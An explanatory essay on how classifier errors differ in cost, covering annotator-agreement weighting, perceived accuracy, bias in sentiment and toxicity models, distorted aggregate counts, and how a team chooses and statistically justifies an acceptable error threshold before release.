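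Kang and Mussmann tried to train classifiers to avoid clear errors by giving clear examples more weight, showing them to the model more often, training only on the clearest ones, or predicting the signed cost directly. None of these methods consistently beat ordinary training. Weighting by cost cut NEC from 4.2% to 3.6% for the turkeys, raised it from 10.4% to 11.1% for the plants, and made almost no difference on Jigsaw. These figures are for image models that had not been fine-tuned; with fine-tuning, weighting helped with the plants. Weighting helped most reliably on artificial data in which the cost was easy to predict from the input. The researchers suspect that it needs this condition to work, but they haven't tested that directly. For now, NEC is more useful for evaluating classifiers than for training them.

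### How accurate a classifier seems

Another argument for weighting clear errors more heavily is that users notice them. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, tested this with sentences by people describing either a jacket or a laptop they wanted to buy. The researchers knew which product each writer meant, even when the sentence gave no clue. They first had 54 crowd workers sort the sentences by product. Everyone got the easy sentences right, such as a request for lots of pockets and a hood. Between 70% and 80% of workers got the difficult ones right, and about half got "impossible" ones right, such as a plan to buy "a new cheap one".

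The researchers then wrote the output of five fictional classifiers by hand and assigned 45 participants to each. Each of the 225 participants saw 30 sentences with one classifier's labels, said whether each label was correct, and then estimated how many had been correct. Three of the classifiers had the same mix of sentences and made eight errors each, so they were equally accurate, but they erred on different kinds of sentence.

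| Classifier | True accuracy | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight errors, all on easy sentences | 73% | 66% |
| Eight errors, all on difficult sentences | 73% | 73% |
| Eight errors, all on impossible sentences | 73% | 78% |
| No errors, same mix of sentences | 100% | 82% |
| No errors, easy sentences only | 100% | 95% |

The differences among the first three are larger than chance would explain. Participants also underrated the classifier that made no errors on the mixed sentences, presumably because they doubted some of its correct labels. Compared with that classifier, eight errors on easy sentences lowered perceived accuracy by 16 points. Eight errors on impossible sentences lowered it by 4 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

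This supports the claim that clear errors do more damage to a classifier's reputation, but it is weaker support for the claim that they do more harm. The classifier that erred on impossible sentences got only two of those ten right, yet participants agreed with 67% of its labels for them. Several explained that they had said yes when in doubt, so they had often missed the errors rather than noticed and forgiven them. An error can also do just as much harm when the case is unclear. A shopper who wants a cheap laptop and gets a page of jackets has the same problem whether or not a stranger could have guessed what she meant.

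Papenmeier and colleagues suggest giving every item a "perception weight" so that evaluators can predict how accurate a classifier will seem. They also warn that optimising a classifier for perceived accuracy could manipulate users into overestimating it and relying on it too much. A developer could raise perceived accuracy without removing any errors, by shifting them to items that users can't check. This is easy to do in content moderation, since most users never see what a platform has removed.

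Reputation also affects whether people use a system. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) showed about 900 current or expecting parents useless answers from a parenting-advice chatbot. Some answers misunderstood the question as a person might, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which one to buy. Others were just as useless but stranger, because they were less related to the question. Afterwards, 49% of parents who had seen the understandable errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who had seen the strange ones. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so the parents read too much into the strange errors. People tend to assume that whatever fails at something easy must be bad at everything, a fair guess about a person that works poorly for a language model.

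How clear-cut the case was may affect people's behavior less in other settings. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and then bid real money to use it. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. Errors on easy diagrams lowered people's expectations of AI more, but the number of errors had the clearer effect on bids.

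Users also respond to patterns of error, which NEC ignores because it scores each item separately. Bracamonte, Hidano and Kiyomoto (2022), in *Effect of Errors on the Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, asked people to choose between two sentiment classifiers for film reviews, one 87% accurate and the other 89%. Participants also saw which words had influenced each label. Fewer chose the more accurate classifier when it repeatedly treated "recommend" as unfavourable than when the faults in its explanations looked random. Their reluctance was reasonable, because a classifier with that fault will probably make the same mistake on many more reviews.

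### When annotators disagree about serious abuse

The plain-language summary of *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* contrasts missing a clearly hateful comment with misclassifying a borderline joke. Most people would agree that the first error is worse, but the two cases differ in severity as well as clarity, so the example doesn't show which difference makes it worse. A better test would compare a mild insult that all ten annotators recognise with a veiled threat that only six notice. NEC gives missing the insult seven times the weight of missing the threat, though the person who received the threat would surely disagree with that weighting.

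There is evidence that veiled hostility does damage. *Not So Subtle* (Jones, Peddie and colleagues, 2016) combined earlier studies and found that subtle discrimination was linked to bad outcomes for its targets about as strongly as overt discrimination was. These correlations can't prove that either kind caused the outcomes. In an experiment reported in *Cognitive costs of exposure to racial prejudice*, participants read job files in which an evaluator's hiring recommendations were unprejudiced, ambiguously prejudiced or blatantly prejudiced, and then took a test of concentration. Black participants did worst after the ambiguous files, and White participants after the blatant ones. The experiment measured a short-term effect and didn't involve online comments, but it shows that prejudice can affect the targeted group more because it is hard to identify.

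Annotators tend to disagree about implicit hate. In *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), three native speakers labelled each of 10,000 Persian tweets. About 16% of the tweets with implicit hate needed a discussion to settle the labels, compared with 6% of those with explicit hate. Among the implicit ones, disagreement was greatest over tweets that relied on cultural or historical references, mainly because some annotators didn't recognise the allusions. A split vote on such a tweet doesn't mean that both labels are defensible, because one annotator may know something that the other two don't.

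The discount could also apply to a large share of hateful posts. In *Latent Hatred* (2021), crowd workers labelled 4,909 tweets as implicit hate and only 933 as explicit hate. All three workers agreed on fewer than half of the tweets in the whole collection.

Training can reverse the pattern. The annotators for *Deciphering Implicit Hate* (2021) all had previous experience and at least four weeks of training, and they agreed more often about implicit hate than about explicit hate. The researchers suggest this may be because their instructions explained implicit hate more fully, and because it can be hard to tell whether an author is using a slur hatefully or reclaiming it. So a comment's cost under NEC depends partly on the quality of the annotators' instructions, which has no bearing on how much the comment hurts its target.

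Annotators can also agree and be wrong. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, point out that members of the group a comment targets may be a small part of the annotator pool and may disagree with the majority. Suppose ten people rate a coded remark, and only the two who belong to the targeted group recognise it as hateful. The official label is then "acceptable", by 8 votes to 2. The metric counts leaving the remark up as correct and removing it as an error with a weight of log(9/3), or 1.10, more than three times the weight of an error on a 6–4 comment.

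This risk applies to the Jigsaw data, which come from the Civil Comments archive. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites research in which African American and LGBTQ raters judged comments from that archive to be more toxic than a control group did. Some of the errors given little weight in Kang and Mussmann's results may therefore be comments that the targeted group found plainly toxic.

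Disagreement about a comment can be a reason to review it more closely rather than give its errors less weight. Suppose a classifier has a 50% chance of being wrong about a 6–4 comment and a 10% chance of being wrong about a 10–0 comment. Under NEC, the expected cost of deciding automatically is 0.17 for the first and 0.24 for the second, so if a review costs 0.2, only the second is worth sending to a moderator. Skipping review of the 6–4 comment is sensible when the split reflects taste, since a moderator would only add one more opinion. It is a mistake when the split reflects missing knowledge, such as an allusion some raters didn't recognize, because a moderator who understands it could settle the matter. Fleisig and colleagues suggest sending comments to people when their model predicts a lot of disagreement.

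Researchers have also used disagreement among annotators to lower classifiers' scores. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, describes a method called *disagreement deconvolution*, which adjusts performance scores for this disagreement because no label can satisfy everyone on a divided comment. In the earlier ten-comment test, a classifier that matched every majority would have an NEC of zero, but it would agree with only 80% of the individual votes. NEC treats the other 20% as nearly harmless, while a score based on individual opinions counts each of them as an error. The votes alone can't show which approach is right.

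### Misses and false alarms still need separate weights

NEC assigns the same cost, 2.40, to missing a comment that all ten annotators called toxic and to removing one that all ten called acceptable, so it doesn't replace a cost ratio. On Jigsaw, it may even shift the weighting in the wrong direction. Annotators tended to agree less about toxic comments than about acceptable ones, so the average toxic comment carries a lower cost, and toxic comments as a group count for less than they would in an ordinary error rate.

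Across the Jigsaw models and training methods, the rankings by NEC and by F2, a version of F1 that favours recall, were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation 0.02). Kang and Mussmann warn that a team choosing by F2 could get many serious errors. A team more worried about missed abuse could equally conclude that choosing by NEC is risky.

The evaluator can fix this by multiplying the cost of missing each toxic comment by λ. With λ = 5, missing a 10–0 comment costs 12.0, missing a 6–4 comment costs 1.7, and removing a unanimously acceptable comment still costs 2.40. On Jigsaw, the NEC of flagging nothing would rise from about 2.7% to about 12%. Kang and Mussmann's framework allows for this, as they say that costs such as the effect on users or legal liability can supplement or replace the votes. A severity rating could correct the comparison between the insult and the veiled threat in the same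 way. But the votes don't provide λ or the severity, so a team that uses NEC has to get both from another source.

### Safeguards for the annotator panel

Kang and Mussmann acknowledge that a unanimous vote may reflect a shared bias. They also warn that a company could call ambiguous cases "low-cost" to excuse poor performance on content that affects marginalised groups. They recommend two safeguards.

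The first is to recruit annotators who differ in ways that matter for the task, such as demographics, experience and expertise, and to report who they were alongside any NEC. This is necessary but may not be enough for small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the population, about 60% of randomly drawn panels of ten will include no one from it. An evaluator could instead recruit extra annotators from the groups that a comment targets and report their votes separately. Where that isn't possible, a model like the one Fleisig and colleagues built can estimate how members of the targeted group would rate a comment, although this doesn't replace asking them. Their model predicted those ratings 22% better than a baseline that ignored differences between annotators.

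The second safeguard is to check, before using the costs, whether they vary with protected characteristics. For example, an evaluator could compare the average cost of comments about each group. If comments about disabled people averaged 0.8 and all comments averaged 2.0, a typical error on the former would count only 40% as much. The annotators might have found those comments harder, or they might have missed something that disabled people would notice, and the evaluator should find out which before giving those errors less weight. This check detects low agreement but not confident agreement on the wrong label, as in the 2–8 vote, so it works only alongside separate votes from the targeted group.

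## When a sentiment error only changes perception and when it does harm

Sentiment errors can do harm as well as mislead people, so a company may need to account for them as carefully as it does for moderation errors, and not just report one accuracy figure. They are commonly seen as less serious because a misclassified review might only give a shopper a slightly wrong idea of a kettle, while a misclassified comment can be wrongly removed, which silences its author, or wrongly left up, which exposes someone to abuse.

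Whether a misclassification does harm depends on what people or software do with the label. In many ordinary uses, sentiment errors only change perception while moderation errors do harm, but the type of label is just a rough guide. Developers have built sentiment scores into hiring tools, and a platform can use a moderation label merely to add a line of text above a post.

### Hazards task by task

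In an appendix, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues went through more than 50 language datasets and applied their risk grading to each task that had a realistic use. The table gives some of their ratings for reviews and hate speech.

| Task | Who is affected | Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Buyer | A beer they don't like | Low | Low | Low |
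| Sentiment of book reviews | Buyer | A book they don't like | Low | Low | Low |
| Fake hotel reviews | Guest | A disappointing hotel | Low | Generally low | Low |
| Fake hotel reviews | Hotel management | Public complaints, lost customers | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Hate speech | Moderator | Trouble at work after repeated mistakes | Undetermined | Moderate | Can be moderate |
| Hate speech | Target of an attack, or author of a harmless post | Mental health harms | Undetermined | Can be moderate | Can be moderate |

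For comparison, they rated the task of recommending medical treatments from published research as high risk, because a wrong answer could hurt patients.

The ratings broadly support the common view, but they are informed opinions. The researchers say they judged worst-case severity subjectively. They estimated probability from the performance of the best models. They considered it low for reviews because current models classify reviews accurately, but left it open for hate speech, so they only suggest that the risk there may be moderate.

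The sentiment rows also leave out harm to the seller. For beer, books, films, laptops and restaurants, the researchers saw no noteworthy effect beyond the buyer's disappointment. Yet in the hotel entry, which concerns fake reviews rather than sentiment, they accept that repeated errors can hurt a business to some degree, and a small brewery may depend on its reviews as much as a hotel does.

Each rating also assumes one particular use. Misclassifying beer reviews is low risk if someone is using the scores to choose a drink. If a supermarket uses the same scores to decide which breweries to drop, a brewery could lose its largest customer, although the classifier and its error rate are the same. The hotel entry is rated low risk partly because people weigh several factors before they book. That protection disappears when software acts on the score alone.

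### Scores that change with the person mentioned

Some sentiment errors fall mainly on particular groups and can cause representational or allocative harm. *Representational harm* means demeaning or misrepresenting a group, for example by treating ordinary sentences about deaf people as unpleasant. *Allocative harm* means withholding something from people, such as a job, a loan or a quick reply from customer service.

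*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) was an early large test of whether sentiment scores change with the person mentioned. It used 8,640 short sentences built from eleven templates, with versions that differed only in the person, such as a heartbreaking conversation with "my mom" or "my dad". Teams in a research competition ran 219 systems on the sentences without knowing what the sentences were for. More than 75% of the systems consistently gave higher scores to one gender or one race. Of the 36 systems that rated how favourable a sentence was, 29 scored sentences with typically European American names higher, four scored those with African American names higher, and three showed no significant difference.

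The gaps were small, averaging no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the largest for a single pair of sentences was 0.34. Kiritchenko and Mohammad left open whether gaps of that size matter in practice, which depends on how the scores are used. Suppose a help desk gives priority to every message that scores below 0.30. A complaint about how staff treated "my son" scores 0.29 and gets an answer within the hour, while the same complaint about "my daughter" scores 0.31 and waits until the next day. On a monthly chart of customer mood, the same gap would be barely visible.

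Most of the systems without a significant gap did poorly on the competition's ordinary test, so choosing the most accurate system would not have solved the problem. Newer models need their own tests too. *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) ran the same sentences through several small language models, and all of them assigned slightly more intense emotions to women than to men. The pattern for race varied by model. One consistently gave higher intensity to European American names, while another gave marginally higher intensity to African American ones.

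*BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write more varied test sentences and tried them on 14 sentiment models that anyone can download. Each test case was one sentence in several versions, each mentioning a different group. A model failed the case if it gave any two versions different labels or scores more than 0.2 apart. On average, the models failed 20.5% of the cases about disability, roughly 17% of those about religion or sexual orientation, and 14% of those about nationality. For disability, the failure rate ranged from 7% for the best model to 50% for the worst.

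These figures show that the scores are unstable, but not that the models rate disabled people lower than others. The disability cases compared blind, deaf and autistic people and wheelchair users with one another, not with people without disabilities. Some versions also differed in more than the group they mentioned. For example, a blind student's paintings were "tactile" while an autistic student's were "vibrant", and that difference in wording could reasonably change the score a little.

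Older research suggests that classifier errors tend to be biased against disabled people. *DisaBench* (2026) cites a 2020 finding that toxicity classifiers give disproportionately negative scores to text that mentions disability. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites a 2023 study that found high levels of bias against disabled people in both toxicity and sentiment models.

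A short, fixed list of test sentences can miss such problems. Kardkovács and colleagues found no difference between "he" and "she" in a sentence about someone immersed in writing code, but found one after rephrasing and restructuring it. An evaluator who reports that a model passed a bias test should publish the test sentences, or at least describe how varied they were.

Political names shift scores as well. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into each of 450 sentences from European news. They had seven language models label, in six languages, how favourable each sentence was to the person named. The label should depend only on the sentence, so they measured how much it varied with the name by calculating the entropy of each sentence's labels and averaging over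 the sentences. Entropy is zero if every name gets the same label and rises as the labels spread out.

Every combination of model and language showed some inconsistency. The models tended to label the same sentence more favourably when it named a left-wing, centre-left or centrist politician than when it named one on the right or far right. Within a model family, larger models were more accurate but showed this tendency more strongly. Replacing the real names with invented ones reduced the inconsistency and, in most cases, slightly improved accuracy, so teams that score news coverage can use it as a simple partial remedy.

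A newspaper reader who sees a chart based on such scores may believe that the press is harsher on the right than it is. This is a perception error, but its effect may not be minor, because a regulator or a party could act on the chart.

It is harder to say whether a biased score does representational harm when nobody sees it. If a low score for "deaf" sits in a database and affects no decision, no deaf person is worse off yet. The harm begins when a company publishes a ranking of "negative topics" or a filter hides posts by deaf users. But companies often reuse scores for new purposes, and the people affected rarely know when they do. An evaluator should therefore report the bias as a defect before it harms anyone.

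### When one score decides one case

A reader browsing 40 reviews can ignore a label that looks wrong, but an applicant, an investor or a person in distress may depend on a single score.

Random variation matters a great deal in such cases. In *An Overview of Model Uncertainty and Variability in LLM-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, score one restaurant review 100 times. The reviewer praised the food and service but complained at length about noise. The scores ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, with 0.4 in 63 of the runs.

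The average score was 0.43, and the variation would barely affect a restaurant guide that averaged thousands of such scores. But if a trading program sold a company's shares whenever a text about it scored below 0.45, the same spread of scores would make it sell in 69 runs out of 100 and hold in the other 31, given the same text. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues mention algorithmic trading, but their example of a merger headline is only an illustration, and they did not measure losses. A fixed setting that always produces the same score would remove the variation, but the score could still be wrong.

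In hiring, a biased score can cause allocative harm. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 language models as résumé screeners, using more than 24,000 paired job postings per model. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, had a callback rate 2.12 percentage points higher for White applicants than for Black applicants, or about 21 extra callbacks per 1,000 applications. The later models favoured Black applicants. GPT-3.5 also favoured men over women by 1.92 points, while the later models favoured women or showed no gender gap.

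The audit tested hiring decisions, not sentiment scores, so a company can't use it to measure the bias in its own interview-scoring tool. But it shows that a company can't assume its tool is biased in the same direction as an older model. A single applicant also couldn't detect the gap, because someone who hears nothing back can't know that a different name or score would have led to an interview.

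Kardkovács and colleagues list mental health diagnostics among the uses of sentiment analysis, and here a single error could do far more harm than any purchase. In a hypothetical text helpline that answers the most negative messages first, someone in serious danger might write calmly that everything is arranged and a neighbour will take the dog. If the classifier labels the message neutral, it waits behind 30 angrier ones. Nobody could defend that error as a matter of perception just because the system was built for sentiment.

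### Small errors in large totals

When a company adds up thousands of labels, errors in the count for a category usually don't cancel out, because the classifier has more chances to make one kind of mistake than the other. Random errors in a numerical score do average out if they are as likely to be too high as too low.

Suppose 10% of a hotel chain's reviews are unfavourable. The classifier recognises 90% of those and wrongly labels 5% of the other reviews unfavourable. Its accuracy is 94.5%. The share of reviews that it reports as unfavourable is

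reported share = true share × 0.90 + (1 − true share) × 0.05,

which comes to 9% + 4.5% = 13.5%. The chain overestimates its complaints by more than a third. The few unfavourable reviews that the classifier misses can't make up for the mistakes it makes on the much larger number of other reviews.

Collecting more reviews makes this worse in one respect, because the chain can become very confident of a wrong number. With 100 reviews, the usual 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so the range still includes the true figure of 10%. With 10,000 reviews, the margin shrinks to about 0.7 points, and the range no longer includes the true figure.

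If the two error rates are known, the chain can solve the equation for the true share:

true share = (reported share − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05).

For a reported share of 13.5%, the correction gives 10%. It works only if the error rates from the test apply to the reviews in question. If those rates stay constant, even uncorrected figures give a fair idea of trends. A rise in complaints from 10% to 20% would appear as a rise from 13.5% to 22%, which is slightly too small but in the right direction.

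Comparisons between groups are misleading when the classifier's error rates differ between them. Suppose two hotels in a chain each have 10% unfavourable reviews, but many guests at one write in a dialect that the classifier handles badly, so it marks 15% of that hotel's favourable reviews as unfavourable. That hotel's reported share of unfavourable reviews is 22.5%, against 13.5% for the other. If the chain ties bonuses to this figure, staff there lose money because of how their guests write. The assumed gap is not extreme, since one popular emotion classifier wrongly detected anger more than twice as often in tweets in African American English as in General American ones.

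*Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) reports a much larger difference in real data. A sentiment classifier marked 36.48% of language models' English answers as negative, but only 0.68% of their answers in seven other languages. The English answers may have differed in content or tone. The classifier, which was designed for tweets, may also have behaved differently across languages or cut long answers off at different points. The analysis could not separate these explanations. A company with a similar chart should therefore have people label a sample in each language before concluding that English speakers are hearing worse things about it.

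Errors can also create false relationships in the data or hide real ones. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) compared human labels on 448,000 news comments with labels from Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it was more likely to label a comment toxic by mistake if the commenter disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. With Perspective's labels, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic, but the human labels showed no such relationship. In a second analysis, Perspective's labels hid a direct link between likes and identity disclosure.

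The classifier here measured toxicity, but sentiment classifiers can also produce false findings like this one. At first such a finding only misleads researchers, but it can later change policy, for instance if a platform redesigns its like button because of it.

Reporting a classifier's accuracy doesn't correct the measurements that its errors distort. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that had used text classifiers, and 85% of them gave figures such as precision or recall. Only 19% stated that misclassification might affect their measurements, and one corrected for it. They recommend labelling a sample by hand and using it to adjust the statistical analysis. In their simulations, this correction gave useful results even with a biased classifier of modest accuracy. Anyone who publishes totals can do the same with a few days of labelling.

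### How much harm moderation errors do

A moderation classifier can also make errors that only change perception. Suppose a platform adds the line "Some readers may find this upsetting" above a post, but leaves the post where it was in the feed and does not count the label against the author. If the label is wrong, readers may expect something worse than they find, and most will correct their impression within a sentence or two of reading.

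The error becomes harmful if the notice calls a named teacher's post "hateful" and parents see it, or if the platform later starts suspending users after five notices. A missing notice can also matter, because most of the disabled users in one study wanted a warning before hateful posts and would see the abuse unprepared without one.

When a platform deletes a post or leaves up a threat, the immediate harm is clear, but the longer-term effects are less certain. The best evidence on missed abuse comes from Jones and colleagues' research on discrimination and from the experiment with prejudiced job files, but neither studied posts that a classifier had missed.

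Evidence about wrongful removals is even more indirect. Meta's precision figures and the audit of commercial services by Hartmann and colleagues count mistakes, but they don't record whether the people affected stopped posting, lost income or felt humiliated. The ratings that Lammerts and colleagues collected show how bad errors seem to bystanders, not how much they harm the people affected. An evaluator can therefore reasonably treat wrongful removals and missed threats as harmful, but has little basis for estimating the harm precisely.

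Platforms could measure the harm from moderation errors without causing more of it. If the removal threshold is 0.90, they can take acceptable comments that scored between 0.89 and 0.91 and compare the commenters on either side of the threshold. The comments are nearly alike, but the platform removed only those above 0.90, so a difference in how many commenters were still posting a month later would probably be an effect of removal. The same comparison with hateful comments would show what happens to targets when the platform fails to remove a hateful comment. The main limit of this method is that it covers only borderline scores, and the most blatant mistakes may hurt more.

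### Four questions about a use

An evaluator can sort most errors by asking who acts on the label, whether the act can be undone, whether the person affected can see it, and whether errors accumulate.

It matters whether a person or a program acts on a label, because a person who has other information can discount it. A shopper can read the reviews, and a film-goer can ask a friend, but a program that drops a supplier or rejects an applicant uses only the score it receives. Having an employee approve these decisions isn't enough if the employee has no time or information to disagree, as may happen when they must approve 400 a day.

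Undoing an act takes time, and some losses happen in the meantime. A shop can refund a kettle in a week with little harm done, but if a platform takes a week to restore a deleted comment, the conversation is already over. Nobody can undo the delay at the helpline. If the worst likely outcome is irreversible, that alone is enough to treat the error as harmful.

Sentiment errors can be harder to notice than moderation errors. Someone whose post is deleted usually finds out and may be able to appeal. A job applicant with a low interview score, or a customer whose message went to the back of the queue, hears nothing. Hidden errors aren't always harmful, but the harmful ones last longer because the people with the most reason to complain don't know about them.

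Errors can accumulate in a total, as with the hotel chain, or against one person, as when each wrongful removal counts towards a suspension. The evaluator should look for errors that repeatedly affect the same seller, dialect or group. The evaluator can safely describe an error as changing only perception when a person weighs the label with other information, the decision is easy to reverse, and the same loss doesn't keep falling on the same people. Otherwise, the evaluator should treat the error as potentially harmful until there is evidence that it isn't.

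The table applies the questions to the green ticks on a shop's product pages and to the automatic removal of hateful comments, with a suspension after three removals.

| | Product-page ticks | Automatic removal |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts on the label? | The shopper | The platform's software |
| Can the act be undone? | The shopper can return the product; the seller can't recover a lost sale | An appeal can restore the comment, but often too late for the conversation |
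| Can the affected person see it? | Shopper and seller see the tick, but not the labels behind it | The author sees the removal; the target sees a missed comment |
| Do errors accumulate? | Yes, for features with close to even opinions | Yes, towards a suspension |

### What the evaluator should publish

For the shop, suppose the classifier labels 10% of favourable comments unfavourable and 2% of unfavourable comments favourable. If *s* is the true favourable share, the reported share is 0.90*s* + 0.02(1 − *s*). It exceeds one half only when *s* is above about 54.5%. A feature that 53% of customers praise will usually lose its tick, and the more reviews it has, the more certain the loss becomes. Hardly any feature will gain a tick it doesn't deserve, so the errors run almost entirely against sellers. The shop could publish this statement:

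> On 2,000 hand-labelled comments, our classifier labelled 10% of favourable comments as unfavourable and 2% of unfavourable comments as favourable. If between 50% and 54% of customers praise a feature, it will usually show an orange minus instead of the correct green tick. Shoppers may pass over a product they would have liked, though they can check by reading the reviews. Sellers can ask us to recount a feature by hand, but they may already have lost sales they cannot recover. We have not tested whether errors are more common in reviews that mention disability or use a regional dialect. Nobody should use these labels to rank sellers or remove products.

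These are mostly perception errors for the shopper, though they can harm the seller of a popular but divisive product. An accuracy figure above 90% does not measure that harm.

For the platform, take classifier A from the earlier comparison, which wrongly flags 1% of acceptable comments and misses 20% of hateful ones. Someone who writes 100 acceptable comments can expect one wrongful removal. If the errors are independent, the chance of three or more, and so of losing the account, is about 8%. For a group with a false-alarm rate of 3%, the chance is about 58%. A threefold difference in the error rate has become a sevenfold difference in suspensions. (Real errors aren't independent, because people reuse the same words. Someone whose favourite expression sets off the classifier could reach three removals in an afternoon.) The platform's statement needs to include the suspension rule as well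 as the classifier:

Of every 100,000 comments, about 2,000 are hateful. Our system removes about 980 comments that break no rule and leaves up about 400 hateful ones. People whose comments are wrongly removed lose their part in a conversation until an appeal succeeds, which takes 20 hours on average. We suspend an account after three removals. We estimate that, without appeals, 8% of people who post 100 acceptable comments would have their accounts suspended by mistake. Among those who write in the dialect our system handles worst, 58% would. People targeted by a hateful comment we miss can read it until someone reports it and a moderator responds, which takes three hours on average. We have not measured how either error affects people's health, income or willingness to keep posting.

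The figures are invented, but a platform could get most of them from a labelled sample and its own appeal records. Its managers could then use the real figures to decide what to change first. If automatic removals no longer counted towards suspension, for example, these mistaken suspensions would stop without any change to the classifier.

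## How an acceptable error rate is chosen and justified before release

How serious an error is depends on how people or software use the classifier's output, so a team has to choose an acceptable error rate for each use. The best time to choose it is before release, when the team can still change the action taken on the output, improve the classifier or decide not to launch.

### From the action to the threshold

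A hypothetical news site receives 20,000 comments a day and wants software to remove the hateful ones. The team starts by writing down what the software will do and who will be affected. The software will delete a comment immediately, but the author can appeal, and removals won't count towards a ban. Its errors will affect authors, the targets of abuse, and the moderators who handle appeals and reports.

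The team then labels a random sample of the site's own comments and finds that about 1% are hateful, so it expects 200 hateful comments and 19,800 acceptable ones a day. Figures from elsewhere are a poor substitute. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built a moderation classifier. Only 0.04% of the sampled user prompts included self-harm, and 0.017% included hateful threats. Models trained on public datasets did badly on this traffic, probably because the real texts were very different and usually much longer.

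The team next sets the limits and the cost ratio, and gives a reason for each specific number. "We value free speech" is a reason for a low false-alarm limit, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be 1% rather than 3%. The site has one moderator for appeals, who can handle about 200 a day, so it allows the software to remove at most 1% of acceptable comments, or 198 a day. Even if every author appealed, each would get an answer within a day. The site allows at most 25% of hateful comments to get through, or 50 a day, because a second moderator can deal with that many reports within an hour. The team estimates the cost ratio, λ, at about 10 from a survey of readers, including people who have been abused in the comments.

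It can now compare thresholds on recent comments that it didn't use for training.

| Threshold | Hateful comments missed | Acceptable comments removed | Misses a day | Wrongful removals a day | Daily cost, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12% | 1.9% | 24 | 376 | 616 |
| 0.7 | 18% | 0.9% | 36 | 178 | 538 |
| 0.8 | 27% | 0.4% | 54 | 79 | 619 |

Only 0.7 meets both limits, and it has the lowest cost. The team couldn't have borrowed a threshold from another task. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) tested Jev and eight similar models on contact centre tasks. When Jev was at least 90% confident about what a caller wanted, it was right 97% of the time. When another model, GPT-6-Luna-Decisions, was that confident about how a call had ended, it was right only 75% of the time. Four other models, including Jev, were that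 confident about how a call had ended on only 14% to 28% of calls, so a company relying on them would have had to send most calls elsewhere.

The team then checks how wrong its assumptions could be before its choice of threshold would change. Among the three thresholds, 0.7 has the lowest cost for any λ between 5.5 and 16.5, so the survey estimate of λ doesn't need to be very precise. With λ at 10, 0.7 still has the lowest cost while prevalence is between about 0.55% and 1.6%. If a bitter election pushed prevalence to 2%, a threshold of 0.6 would have a lower cost but exceed the false-alarm limit. The team should decide in advance whether the limit or the cost takes priority.

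Finally, someone signs off on the tolerance, and the record should include the approver's name, the classifier version, the data behind the estimates, and the events that would reopen the decision. For this site, those events could be a prevalence outside the tested range, more than 200 appeals in a day, a new hate speech rule, or a better classifier. Naming the approver tells people whom to question, and listing the events makes it less likely that a tolerance will stay in place only because nobody has reviewed it.

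### How much evidence a limit needs

A low error rate in a small test may be luck. If a classifier's true false-alarm rate is *p*, the chance that it raises no false alarms on *n* acceptable items is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the true false-alarm rate were 1%, a test of 300 acceptable items would produce no false alarms 4.9% of the time. A team that sees none in 300 can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%. The *rule of three* gives a quick estimate of this upper limit, which is roughly 3/*n* after no errors in *n* items. If the test produces one false alarm, the team needs 473 items to support the same 1% limit, and if it produces five, the team needs 1,049.

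Such a small test can also hurt the developer, because a good classifier will often fail it. A classifier with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 300 items. The same classifier would pass a 5,000-item test, which allows up to 38 false alarms for the same limit, more than 99% of the time.

As with misses, the observed false-alarm rate has to be below the limit by some margin. Suppose a classifier raises 40 false alarms on 5,000 acceptable items, a rate of 0.8%. The usual 95% interval is

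0.008 ± 1.96 × √(0.008 × 0.992 / 5,000),

which runs from about 0.55% to 1.05%, so the true rate could be above 1%. (This interval has two ends, while the claim about 300 items concerns only the upper one. Considering only the upper end here still gives a figure just over 1%.) The same 0.8% on 10,000 items would give an interval from about 0.63% to 0.97% and support the limit.

The closer the observed rate is to the limit, the more data the team needs. At a threshold of 0.7, the news site's classifier removed 0.9% of acceptable comments, and the site would need roughly 27,000 acceptable comments to show that the true rate is below 1%. If the site raised the threshold to 0.72, the classifier would remove 0.8% of acceptable comments and miss 20% of hateful ones. About 7,000 acceptable comments would be enough, and the daily cost would rise only from 538 to 558.

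If the classifier misses 20% of hateful comments in the test, the site needs about 220 such comments to show that the true miss rate is below 25%. At 1% prevalence, finding that many means labelling about 22,000 random comments. The same test for self-harm in OpenAI's prompts would require labelling about 550,000. Markov and colleagues found up to 22 times as many undesired examples by choosing text that their model gave high scores or scored as uncertain. This is a good way to collect training data, but a test built only from such text omits harmful items that the model scored as safe with high confidence, so it overstates recall.

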